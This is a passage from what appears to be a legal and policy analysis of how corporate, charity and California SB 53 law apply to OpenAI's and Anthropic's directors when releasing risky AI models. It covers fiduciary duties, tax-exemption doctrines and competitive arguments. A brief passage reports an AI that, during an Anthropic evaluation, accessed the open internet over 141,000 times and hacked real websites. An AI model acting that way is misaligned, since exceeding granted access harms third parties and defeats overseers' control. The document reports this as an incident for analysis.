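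The critics rejected both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

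The published evidence does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI could argue that the rule was ambiguous. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading but found it honest and reasonable, OpenAI would have a defense to the charge of misleading the public about its safeguards, but it would still have failed to comply with its framework. If the clarification in the safety report changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably had to publish an amended framework and a justification within 30 days. If it changed nothing, a court would have to decide what the original wording meant.

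The same argument came up again in July, about a model that OpenAI was using only internally. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the framework's "critical" standard for hacking. A developer can break SB 53 without releasing a model, because its framework must also cover the risks of internal use. But the newer framework existed by July, so a claim under SB 53 would have to start with it.

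### From a violation to a breach of duty

Even if a court found that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in February, the directors would not necessarily have breached their duties. A plaintiff would first have to show that the directors themselves knew about the violation or had made no real effort to learn of violations. An engineer's knowledge would not be enough. If OpenAI's lawyers advised the board that the framework did not require the extra safeguards, the directors believed they were obeying the law and did not act in bad faith, even if the advice was wrong.

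A written warning that a release would break the framework would be much better evidence, and SB 53 makes the board more likely to receive one. A large developer must let employees who manage the most serious risks report dangers and violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report. Directors who receive such reports can hardly claim, as Blue Bell's directors might have, that nobody told them. But a quarterly report can reach them up to three months after a release, and the employee who made it may be wrong.

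Directors who know of a violation are liable only if they also act in bad faith. If they learn of it after a release and order the company to add the missing safeguard, even a slow or clumsy response usually defeats an oversight claim. If they keep selling the model without the safeguard because sales are good, they are knowingly continuing the violation. Directors who knew before the release that it would be illegal, and approved it anyway, would be in the worst position. Officers can be liable too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. A head of safety will often know of a violation before the board does.

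A plaintiff who proved all this would have shown that the directors were disloyal to the corporation, but not that they had betrayed its public mission. The plaintiff would not need to prove that the release harmed humanity, and the directors would not be excused even if it had done humanity a great deal of good. Serious illegality can, however, separately threaten an organization's charitable status.

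More people could also bring this claim than a claim about balancing. Section 367's ownership threshold doesn't apply, so a person who held even a few Anthropic shares when the company knowingly violated SB 53 could probably sue. At the OpenAI Foundation, the attorneys general could bring the claim. But a stockholder's derivative suit could recover only what the company had lost. If the company lost only a $1 million penalty, the lawsuit would probably cost more than it recovered.

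## Whether harm can cancel a charitable or public benefit

A charity that breaks the law seriously enough can lose its tax exemption, even if nobody sues its directors. In England and Wales, an organization isn't a charity if its purpose does more harm than good. These rules have different tests and mostly concern an organization's status, not its individual decisions. That weakens any attempt by critics of an AI developer to combine such rules into one argument that a charity risking a catastrophe no longer benefits the public and is therefore no longer a charity.

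| Rule | Who decides | What has to be shown | What the organization can lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegality (US) | The federal tax authority and then the courts; state courts for trusts | A serious or extensive violation, normally one that a court has found or the charity admits | Its tax exemption, or the power to pursue the illegal purpose |
| Public policy (US) | The same | No doubt that the charity is violating a fundamental public policy | The same |
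| Detriment (England and Wales) | The charity regulator, then tribunals and courts | Clear evidence that the harm outweighs the benefit | Its status as a charity |
| Private benefit (US) | The federal tax authority, then the courts | More than incidental gain to private parties, which the charity must disprove | Its tax exemption |

The English rule does not bind any American court. Of the organizations that control or run OpenAI and Anthropic, only the OpenAI Foundation is a charity that could lose its tax exemption.

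### Illegality and public policy in American law

Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts charities from income tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reads it together with an old rule of trust law, found in the second edition of the Restatement of Trusts, that a charity's purpose may not be illegal or contrary to public policy. In *Rev. Rul. 75-384* (1975), the IRS applied the rule to an antiwar group that urged demonstrators to block traffic and disrupt the work of government. The group did not qualify for exemption because it planned crimes to promote world peace, even though world peace is a lawful aim. The IRS implied that treating an isolated or accidental violation of a regulation the same way would be unfair.

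In *Illegality and Public Policy Considerations*, an early-1990s training text for IRS staff, Wright and Rotz explain that the agency considered both the amount and the seriousness of illegal activity. A charity might have to break local pollution rules a great many times to lose its exemption, but robbing banks would be enough even if it made up only 0.01% of the charity's activities. A violation counted for more if senior people had authorized it knowing the risk, if it was central to the charity's work, and if it could harm the people the charity served. A charity that knowingly released a dangerous model in breach of California's SB 53 could meet all three conditions.

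The IRS was reluctant, however, to decide for itself that a charity had broken a law other than the tax code. It preferred to wait for a court to rule unless the violation was obvious or the charity did not contest it, and it gave less weight to a settlement without a finding of guilt. If a charity were accused of violating SB 53, the IRS would probably wait for California's attorney general to win a case.

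The leading case on public policy is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). The university admitted Black students but expelled anyone who dated or married a person of another race. The Court upheld the IRS's decision to revoke the university's tax exemption, holding that an exempt charity's purpose must not be so at odds with the "common community conscience" that it undermines any public benefit. The university's sincere belief that the Bible required its rule did not change the result.

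The Court also held that the IRS should take this step only when there is no doubt that a charity is violating a fundamental public policy. All three branches of the federal government had opposed racial discrimination in education for years. They have not agreed on how safe an AI model must be. Universal opposition to bioterrorism does not amount to a policy against releasing a general-purpose model that a terrorist might misuse.

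The Court expressly left open whether a charity that does benefit the public can lose its exemption because some of its activities violate a law or public policy, and an AI developer's critics would also face that question. The tax scholar Schmalbeck (2022) wrote that lawyers mostly still wonder how far the ruling extends beyond race.

Revoking an exemption would also do little to stop a release. The Court acknowledged that religious schools could keep their rules without an exemption, and Bob Jones University did not drop its ban on interracial dating until 2000. If the OpenAI Foundation lost its exemption, the model would stay on the market, and state law would still dedicate the Foundation's assets to the Mission. The Foundation would have to pay its new taxes out of those assets.

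The critics would also have to connect the Foundation to the release, because tax law normally treats a subsidiary's acts as its own. According to Wright and Rotz, the IRS held a charity responsible for what its officials did with actual or apparent authority, and for acts the charity later ratified. If the Foundation's safety committee approved the release, that approval would be the obvious connection.

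### The English test of detriment

The English test comes from *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947). The society wanted to ban all experiments on living animals, and claimed a charity's exemption from tax on its investments. The tax commissioners found that such experiments had led to many valuable cures, and that the damage a ban would do to medical research and public health would far outweigh any moral benefit. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed that the benefit and the harm had to be weighed against each other, and refused the exemption.

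The society also lost because its main aim was to change the law, which made its purpose political. Radan, in *Antivivisection and Charity*, asks whether the decision is still good law given later developments in Australia.

Lord Porter dissented. He feared that courts would have to hear rival witnesses on whether a charity really did good, with no method for deciding how much weight to give each consideration. His worry seemed justified in *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission* (2011), in which campaigners argued that fee-paying schools harm society by reducing social mobility. The Upper Tribunal, a senior British court, accepted that it had to weigh harm against benefit if there was evidence of harm. But it said that a purpose that would ordinarily be charitable deserves great weight, and that opponents must clearly demonstrate the harm. The campaigners' evidence fell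 far short of this standard. The tribunal added that some disputes depend so heavily on social and political values that judges can't properly resolve them.

In a dispute about a dangerous AI model, judges could hear evidence on whether the model helps novices grow a virus. But how much risk of an epidemic is worth accepting for faster medical research is closer to the questions that the tribunal left to politics.

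An established charity is also hard to remove from the register. *Public benefit* (2013), a guide from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, says that the trustees of a charity that fails the public benefit test should first consider changing its purpose. The Commission would remove the charity only in the very rare case where no change was possible. A new organization is in a weaker position because it has to establish that it is a charity. The Commission's *Analysis of the law relating to public benefit* (2013) explains that courts will not recognize a purpose as charitable if nobody can prove whether it benefits the public.

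Even clear proof that an established charity's purpose is harmful would not allow its money to be used privately. In the vivisection case, Lord Simonds said that trustees who learn that their charity's purpose is harmful should apply to have its assets redirected under *cy pres*.

An American judge could find the English cases persuasive, since American and English charity law have the same roots and the U.S. Supreme Court drew on English authorities in *Bob Jones*. But the Court asked whether the university's conduct conflicted with settled public policy, and did not tell judges to weigh a charity's benefits against its harms.

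### Private benefit

The private benefit rule limits who may gain from a charity, so it has little to do with whether the charity causes harm. Section 501(c)(3) forbids a charity to pass its net earnings to insiders. The IRS also denies exemption to organizations that serve private interests more than incidentally, even if the people who gain are outsiders. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the U.S. Tax Court denied exemption to a school for political campaign workers because the training mainly helped Republican candidates.

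Wright and Rotz advised IRS staff to consider private benefit thoroughly in any case involving illegality, because illegality is often hard to prove. For example, a hospital that pays its doctors for referring patients may be enriching insiders as well as breaking the law.

OpenAI's investors hold shares in a taxable company and are entitled to returns on them, so a dangerous release that made them rich would not by itself breach the rule. A critic would have to show that the Foundation had given something up for the investors' sake. If its safety committee approved a release because investors wanted to sell their shares at a high price, the critic would have the beginnings of a case, even if the model turned out to be safe.

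### Risked harm and realized harm

The House of Lords considered the harm that a ban on animal experiments would cause, although Parliament had not imposed one. Lord Wright thought that a court had to take account of all the consequences that could be "foreseen or imagined". English law can therefore count a harm that has not occurred.

This reasoning still helps an AI developer whose stated purpose is good. The judges assumed that the society would succeed and asked whether its success would be harmful. If OpenAI succeeds in its Mission, AGI will benefit all of humanity, and a catastrophe would mean that it had failed. So the danger lies in how OpenAI pursues its purpose. But the tribunal in *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission* accepted that a court can consider the harm from carrying out a purpose in a particular way, even if other ways would clearly be charitable.

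The Charity Commission counts harm against a purpose only if it is "reasonable to expect" that the harm will result. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster hardly meets that standard. But the Commission's companion guide for trustees, also called *Public benefit* (2013), advises them to identify and minimize risks, and to make sure that any harm is only a minor consequence. Mass deaths would not be a minor consequence, however unlikely. Trustees may depart from this good-practice advice if they have a good reason. In England, then, a small risk of catastrophe is more likely to cause trouble for the trustees than to threaten the charity's status.

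In the United States, the illegality rule doesn't require any harm. The antiwar group failed to qualify because of the crimes it encouraged, and the IRS did not ask whether the protests had injured anyone. A laboratory that takes a risk forbidden by statute breaks the law immediately, but the rule doesn't apply to a lawful risk, however large. So in practice the rule usually applies to a risk only after a legislature has decided that it is unacceptable.

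None of these authorities gives a formula for weighing a tiny chance of an enormous harm. Suppose a laboratory estimates that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, and that the model will save 500 lives by speeding up medical research. On average, the release would kill 100 people and save 500. But if the true chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, it would kill 1,000 on average. Such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it would be very hard to show clearly that the harm outweighs the benefit, and an established English charity would probably keep its status. Many people would refuse the gamble even at 1 in 10,000, because nobody can reverse a mass killing, but that is the kind of value judgment the tribunal did not want to make.

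### A hospital, a shelter and a laboratory

Suppose a charitable hospital tests a cancer drug that it knows may kill some patients. If the patients gave informed consent and an ethics board approved the trial, the hospital has probably acted lawfully, and even several deaths would not threaten its tax exemption. Its purpose of treating the sick would still be beneficial under the English test, though its trustees should keep the risk as low as they can.

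If the hospital's managers hid earlier deaths to keep patients in the trial, they would be breaking federal rules on consent. The IRS would have reason to review the hospital's tax exemption, because senior people knew of the violation and the victims were the patients the charity was supposed to serve. But the hospital would most likely remain a charity throughout. Regulators would probably stop the trial long before the IRS acted, and families could sue over the patients' injuries.

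Suppose a charity for homeless people runs forty shelters, and the staff at one of them hand out prescription drugs without a license. They may well save lives. But according to Wright and Rotz, the IRS's position was that breaking the law cannot further a charitable purpose, so saving lives would not excuse it. The charity would probably keep its exemption, though, if the staff had acted without permission and the board stopped them when it found out. Wright and Rotz describe an environmental group whose members had minor clashes with the authorities while protesting against hunting. The IRS's lawyers did not blame the group, which had expelled a director involved in several illegal acts. If the shelter charity's board had planned the scheme and extended it to all forty shelters, the charity would look much more like the antiwar group.

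Finally, suppose a nonprofit laboratory releases the model with the 1-in-10,000 chance of a deadly attack. Unlike the hospital's patients, the people at risk have not consented and can't withdraw. That difference is morally important, but it has little effect on the laboratory's exemption if the release is lawful. In England, the regulator could ask whether the trustees had done enough to reduce the risk.

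Directors who knowingly left out a safeguard that a statute required could endanger the laboratory's exemption even if no attack happened. Whether such a statute applies may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. SB 53 requires only the largest developers to follow a framework, so a small nonprofit could take a much larger risk than OpenAI without violating that duty.

### Why a public benefit corporation is different

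A PBC has no charitable status to lose and pays tax like any other business. The balancing requirement has its directors compare harm and benefit, and courts rarely interfere, whereas in the English cases judges make the comparison. A company remains a PBC even if the harm far exceeds the benefit, because the Delaware Code has no procedure for removing PBC status from a company that has harmed the public.

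The balancing covers people "materially affected" by the company's conduct, a phrase the statute does not define. A court should read it to include people who face a serious danger as a group, even if each person's risk is tiny. Directors might argue that the phrase leaves such people out. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over about eight billion people, gives each person a risk of about 1 in 80 million, which is too small for anyone to change their plans. But directors have to decide before they know who the victims will be, and if they could ignore everyone whose individual risk was small, they could ignore almost any catastrophe.

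Even on that reading, the people exposed have no claim of their own and must rely on stockholders to sue. The company must regularly report to its stockholders on the interests of affected people as well as the specific public benefit, so an AI developer that reported only on the good its models had done would omit part of what the statute requires.

### What a broken framework adds

A company's safety framework is not a fundamental public policy, so breaching one would not satisfy the test in *Bob Jones*. A breach matters under the illegality rule only if a statute requires the company to follow its framework. Otherwise, the framework is useful mainly as evidence that the developer foresaw a particular kind of harm and judged the risk unacceptable without certain safeguards. The developer would then find it hard to dismiss the danger as fanciful. In England, the framework could also support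 an argument that the trustees failed to minimize a risk they knew about.

But a court can't measure the harm from the breach alone. The definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how large a disaster the company had in mind, but not how likely it was. Crossing a threshold doesn't establish the likelihood either. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity partly because of the company's own uncertainty.

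A court would also need to know how much protection the missing safeguard would have given. Suppose a framework requires three safeguards, which together would cut the chance of a deadly attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the developer releases the model with only two of them. The chance may still be close to 1 in 100,000 if the third merely duplicated the others, or close to 1 in 10,000 if the other two are easy to get around without it. The developer has broken the same rule either way, and only tests of the two remaining safeguards could show which is true.

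## Whether competition can justify a risky release

A developer can admit that releasing a model without a promised safeguard is dangerous and still defend the release, by arguing that holding the model back would be more dangerous. If less careful companies are about to release something similar, humanity may be better off with a careful company in the lead. Critics will find this harder to answer than a claim that the model is safe, because it accepts their view of the danger and appeals to the same mission. The argument goes:

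1. Rivals will release comparable systems whatever the developer does.
2. The developer is more careful than they are.
3. If the developer fell behind, it would lose its influence over the safety of AI.
4. So a release that breaks the developer's own safety standard still serves its mission.

Most of the argument that competition can justify a risky release comes from the introduction to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research. Anthropic uses this reasoning to explain why it dropped its promise to apply certain safeguards regardless of what its competitors do. A board defending a particular release would have to make its own case that the reasoning justifies that release.

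### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a model is the chance that it will cause harm, after allowing for its safeguards. Its marginal risk is how much it adds to the danger that would exist without it. A new model that can help a novice make a pathogen has a high absolute risk, but its marginal risk may be close to zero if three other models that anyone can download already give the same help.

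Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may not all be unavoidable, because a release can change what rivals do, perhaps by showing them what is possible or pushing them to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that concern about speeding up others is one possible reason Anthropic has kept a model called Model 2 for internal use.

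Marginal reasoning can also go wrong when everyone uses it. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model. If all five release, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. If only one holds back, it is 4.9%, and if all five hold back, it is zero. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds only a tenth of a percentage point, yet together they have created the whole 5% risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, partly guards against this by estimating both absolute and marginal risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The company rated the risk as low or very low in all four of its categories, and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things. Because the ratings were so low, the company had little need to point to its rivals.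 The policy also commits Anthropic to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

### What the companies' own documents allow

Both companies have written rules about their rivals' conduct. GovAI traced how Anthropic's exception widened between the first two versions of its policy.

| Document | What has to happen first | What the company may or will do |
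| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy, first version (2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | It might loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic's policy, second version (2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to act |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
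| The same | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety | It will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower the safeguards it requires, if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
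| OpenAI Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first | It will stop competing with the project and start helping it |

Neither of the two commitments to delay in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy applies when rivals are close behind and careless, which is when the competitive argument matters most. In cases that neither commitment covers, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. A risky release in that situation might therefore not breach the policy, so Anthropic would need the competitive argument to justify the risk rather than to excuse a breach.

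OpenAI's clause is narrower. It applies only after a rival has acted, so a director who expects a competitor's release next month can't rely on it yet. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Lowering its safeguards would not break the framework if OpenAI met these conditions. If it didn't meet them, a plaintiff could point out that the company had written a test for when competition justifies lowering safeguards and then failed to apply it.

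The Charter, by contrast, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a careful project that is close to building AGI first. OpenAI gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also decides whether the project is careful enough, so it can easily avoid the promise. But the promise makes sense only if a rival's success can serve the mission better than OpenAI's own. Directors who took it seriously would have to ask which rival was ahead, since the case for racing a careless company does not justify racing a careful one.

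### Testing the premises

Rivals sometimes pause their own work, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. That month, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen". A rival will often release something comparable eventually, but if the rival's model is six months away, the developer can spend one month finishing a safeguard and still be first.

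It is also hard to establish which companies are more careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so there are careless companies to worry about. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Even if the grades are fair, these three do not seem the most likely to take the lead if Anthropic or OpenAI held back a model. Anthropic and OpenAI are more obvious threats to each other's lead, and the index placed OpenAI first for risk assessment.

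Careful companies also make serious mistakes. Mowshowitz reports that during one of Anthropic's evaluations its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's troubles that summer.

A company that is more careful than its rivals may still not be careful enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Courts have long made a similar point about accidents. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts. Most other tugs lacked them too, but the court said that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A judge interpreting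 "responsibly" in Anthropic's certificate could reason the same way.

A developer that drops a safeguard to stay ahead of careless companies also weakens its claim to be more careful than they are. If it does so every time they catch up, the difference that was supposed to justify its lead will disappear.

The claim about influence has better support. Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company shows that responsible development is possible and others have to follow. In a reply to a critic of the company, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he said he had repeatedly learned that this works far better from the frontier. There is some evidence for this, since according to GovAI, eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

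Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of its own models, so it seems to have needed only to be near the frontier to have influence. That influence can also lower standards. GovAI worries that other companies will cite Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

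Even if the developer is right about all this, it has only shown that it should stay near the frontier. It still has to explain why staying there requires releasing this model now, without this safeguard. If the safeguard would take two weeks to finish, an argument about which company leads the industry is barely relevant to the decision.

### A hypothetical release

In a hypothetical case, a company's model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework, and the board must decide whether to release it before the required safeguards are ready. The board's advisers estimate a 2% chance of catastrophe if the company releases the model and a 3% chance if it doesn't, because a careless rival may take the lead. On these estimates, the release is dangerous but lowers the total risk by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, releasing the model saves a million lives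 on average.

If the chance of catastrophe after holding back is 1% instead, releasing the model adds a percentage point of risk and causes a million more deaths on average. The model, its tests and its missing safeguards are the same as before, so the conclusion reverses only because of a different guess about the rest of the industry.

That guess may depend on a single judgment about how likely the careless rival is to take the lead if the company holds back. Suppose that holding back leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe if the rival takes the lead and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The table shows how the answer changes with the rival's chance of taking the lead.

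| Chance that the rival takes the lead | Chance of catastrophe if the company holds back | Safer choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% | Hold back |
| 25% | 2% | No difference |
| 50% | 3% | Release |

So directors should release the model if they put the rival's chance at 40% but not if they put it at 10%, and intelligent, honest directors could hold either estimate.

The comparison also leaves out other options. The company might finish the safeguards in six weeks, or release the model only to vetted customers. If either would cut the chance of catastrophe to 1.5%, a board that considered only immediate release and holding back indefinitely would have missed the best choice, even on the estimates most favorable to release.

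A court would seldom decide whether an estimate of 3% or 1% was right. No one has a record of similar events from which to calculate the figure, and much of the evidence about rivals is secret. The outcome would not settle the question either, since a year without a catastrophe is likely at either figure. A judge could more easily find that the directors never asked for an estimate, or that they wrote down 3% without giving a reason after their staff had told them 1%.

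### What a board would need to know

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives a fair starting list of what to consider. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

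A board deciding on a particular release would also need evidence of when a rival's model is likely to appear, whether that model has the same dangerous ability, and how well the rival's safeguards withstand attacks. It would also need an estimate of how much influence the company would lose through a short delay. Some of this information may be impossible to get. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply.

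The people who write the analysis have a reason to conclude that the release is justified. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy included a promise to pause, with an exception for rivals' conduct, which would have given the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic has since dropped the promise, but the incentive remains because the company must still explain why the benefits of a risky model justify the danger.

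Anthropic's main check is that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. If the report relies on it less, the company must document the argument but does not need their approval, and someone has to judge which case applies. The trustees would also approve a periodic report rather than the release itself, and the policy does not clearly require approval before the model is released.

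### When the decision-makers profit

A company that believes the competitive argument will usually make more money by acting on it. Mowshowitz estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. He also reports that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its AI research. Falling behind would therefore hurt stockholders as well as reduce any influence the company has over safety. A director with a large holding could sincerely believe that humanity needs the company to stay ahead, and still have accepted the idea on weaker evidence than someone with no financial stake would demand.

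Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). This is one insider's opinion about the companies' motives, but a plaintiff would look for testimony like it.

The critics' best-known attack came in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first", and calls this a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety organized the statement, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories. The signatories include the law professors Laurence Tribe, Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor,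 but the statement does not allege that Anthropic has broken any law.

The signatories have identified a real difficulty for the company, whose directors could not easily claim later that they did not know of the danger. The company tells investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But this warning does not refute the competitive argument, which starts from the premise that the technology is dangerous.

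Amodei's reply to the earlier critic lists decisions that he says cost Anthropic money, such as adding strict filters against biological misuse, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are useful evidence of sincerity, because a company that used safety only as a cover would not keep making expensive choices for it, but they don't show that the next profitable release is also right.

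Approval of a risky release by people with nothing to gain from it would be more convincing than a founder's assurance. Consent from Anthropic's financially disinterested trustees, or from members of OpenAI's safety committee who own no shares in the business, would count for more than consent from directors whose wealth depends on the stock.

### How the law would treat the argument

Courts usually defer to directors, which helps a board that believed the argument on the basis of good information. At a public benefit corporation, a plaintiff would find it very hard to overcome the safe harbor by challenging the merits of the decision, since informed people outside these companies accept much of the reasoning. Researchers at GovAI largely agree with Anthropic that the collective problem is real. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling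 Policy v3*, went further and called racing "the right move" in the conditions of 2026.

If an attorney general called a dangerous release a clear threat to the OpenAI Foundation's purpose, its directors would answer that every option threatened the purpose and that they chose the one that threatened it least. A court would probably accept this if the directors had compared the options carefully. It should be more skeptical if they relied only on a general belief that somebody worse would otherwise win, because that belief could excuse any release. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's new policy, predicting that rivals' conduct will become "a basically universal excuse".

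On safety issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the Mission. They may still consider competitors, because a careless rival's success could affect whether AGI benefits humanity, but they may not use the rival as cover for protecting revenue. If the minutes show the directors discussing a rival's weak safeguards and how a delay would affect OpenAI's ability to set better standards, that argument is permitted, even if it is wrong. But a court could find that the directors had broken the clause if the minutes show them discussing lost customers and the share price, and a sentence about careless rivals appears only in the final draft.

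Anthropic's directors, who may weigh revenue openly, have less need to disguise a commercial reason as a safety reason.

Competition is no defense to knowingly breaking a statute. But a developer could write an exception based on rivals' conduct into its framework under California's SB 53, and it would then comply with the law if it used the exception as written.

### Proposals for joint limits

If competition forces each laboratory to take risks it would otherwise avoid, an agreement among them would remove much of that excuse. GovAI argued that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later Amodei announced the voluntary pause in general releases, so Anthropic was evidently willing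 to take some action alone.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that OpenAI's proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

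A proposal does not bind anyone, and an agreement between two companies would not restrain a third. But a board that now calls its rivals' releases unavoidable should expect to be asked whether it tried to reach an agreement with them. If OpenAI released a model without its safeguards because Anthropic was about to do the same, while Anthropic was offering to discuss a common limit, the premise that Anthropic's release was unavoidable would look weak.

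Antitrust law gives directors a partial reason for not agreeing with competitors to delay a risky release, because American courts are suspicious of competitors who agree to hold back products. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement between laboratories to limit AI might fare better, especially if it covered only safety testing, but they would run less legal risk by asking Congress to impose the limits.

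## Whether weakening a framework changes the purpose

A board that finds its safety framework too strict can loosen the text instead of breaching it, then release the model in full compliance with the new version. Rewriting the framework doesn't change the organization's legal purpose, which changes only when a company amends its certificate of incorporation or, in a charity's case, when a court steps in. Critics tend to call such a rewrite a change of mission. A better complaint is that an organization can betray its purpose by ceasing to pursue it, even if the stated purpose stays the same, and that a weaker framework may be a step in that direction.

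### Four ways to change course

| Act | Who must approve it | Effect on the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amending a policy | The company's leaders, under the policy's own rules | None |
| Amending the certificate | At a Delaware nonprofit without voting members, normally a majority of the whole board; at a PBC, the board and normally a majority of the voting stock | Changes it once the company files the amendment with the state, though a charity's existing assets may stay tied to the old purpose |
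| Abandoning the purpose in practice | Nobody can approve this | None, so the organization is in breach |
| Redirecting a charity's assets | A court, with the attorney general taking part | The court replaces the purpose with a similar one, or changes the way the charity must pursue it |

Until 2020, Delaware required the holders of two-thirds of a PBC's stock to approve dropping its public benefit. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so unless the certificate requires a larger majority, they could probably pass an amendment dropping the company's public benefit once the board had proposed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's main protection against this is its power to elect a majority of the board.

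Courts redirect a charity's assets under two doctrines. The first, *cy pres* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), lets a court replace a charity's purpose with a similar one if the original has become impossible, impractical or unlawful. A court can't do this just because the money would do more good elsewhere. In *Estate of Buck* (1986), a bequest for charity in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco, had grown from roughly $10 million to several hundred million. The trustee wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. A California court refused because spending the money in Marin was still possible, though inefficient.

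Under the second doctrine, deviation, a court keeps the purpose but changes a term about how to carry it out, usually because circumstances the founder did not foresee would otherwise defeat the purpose. In 2004 a Pennsylvania court let the Barnes Foundation move its art collection from a suburb to central Philadelphia, although its founder had ordered that the pictures stay where they were. The foundation was running out of money, and it could keep teaching art in the new building.

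A safety framework is mostly about means, so if a charity's founding documents or a gift bound it to one, deviation would be the natural doctrine for loosening it. Anthropic defended its February 2026 rewrite by arguing that a pause could backfire if rivals did not pause too. A trustee seeking deviation would have to prove roughly the same thing in court, but Anthropic did not, because its policy was never a term of a trust. *Cy pres* would suit the OpenAI Foundation only if the Mission failed, for example because nobody could build AGI safely. Neither doctrine normally applies to a PBC's business assets.

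### A college and two hospitals

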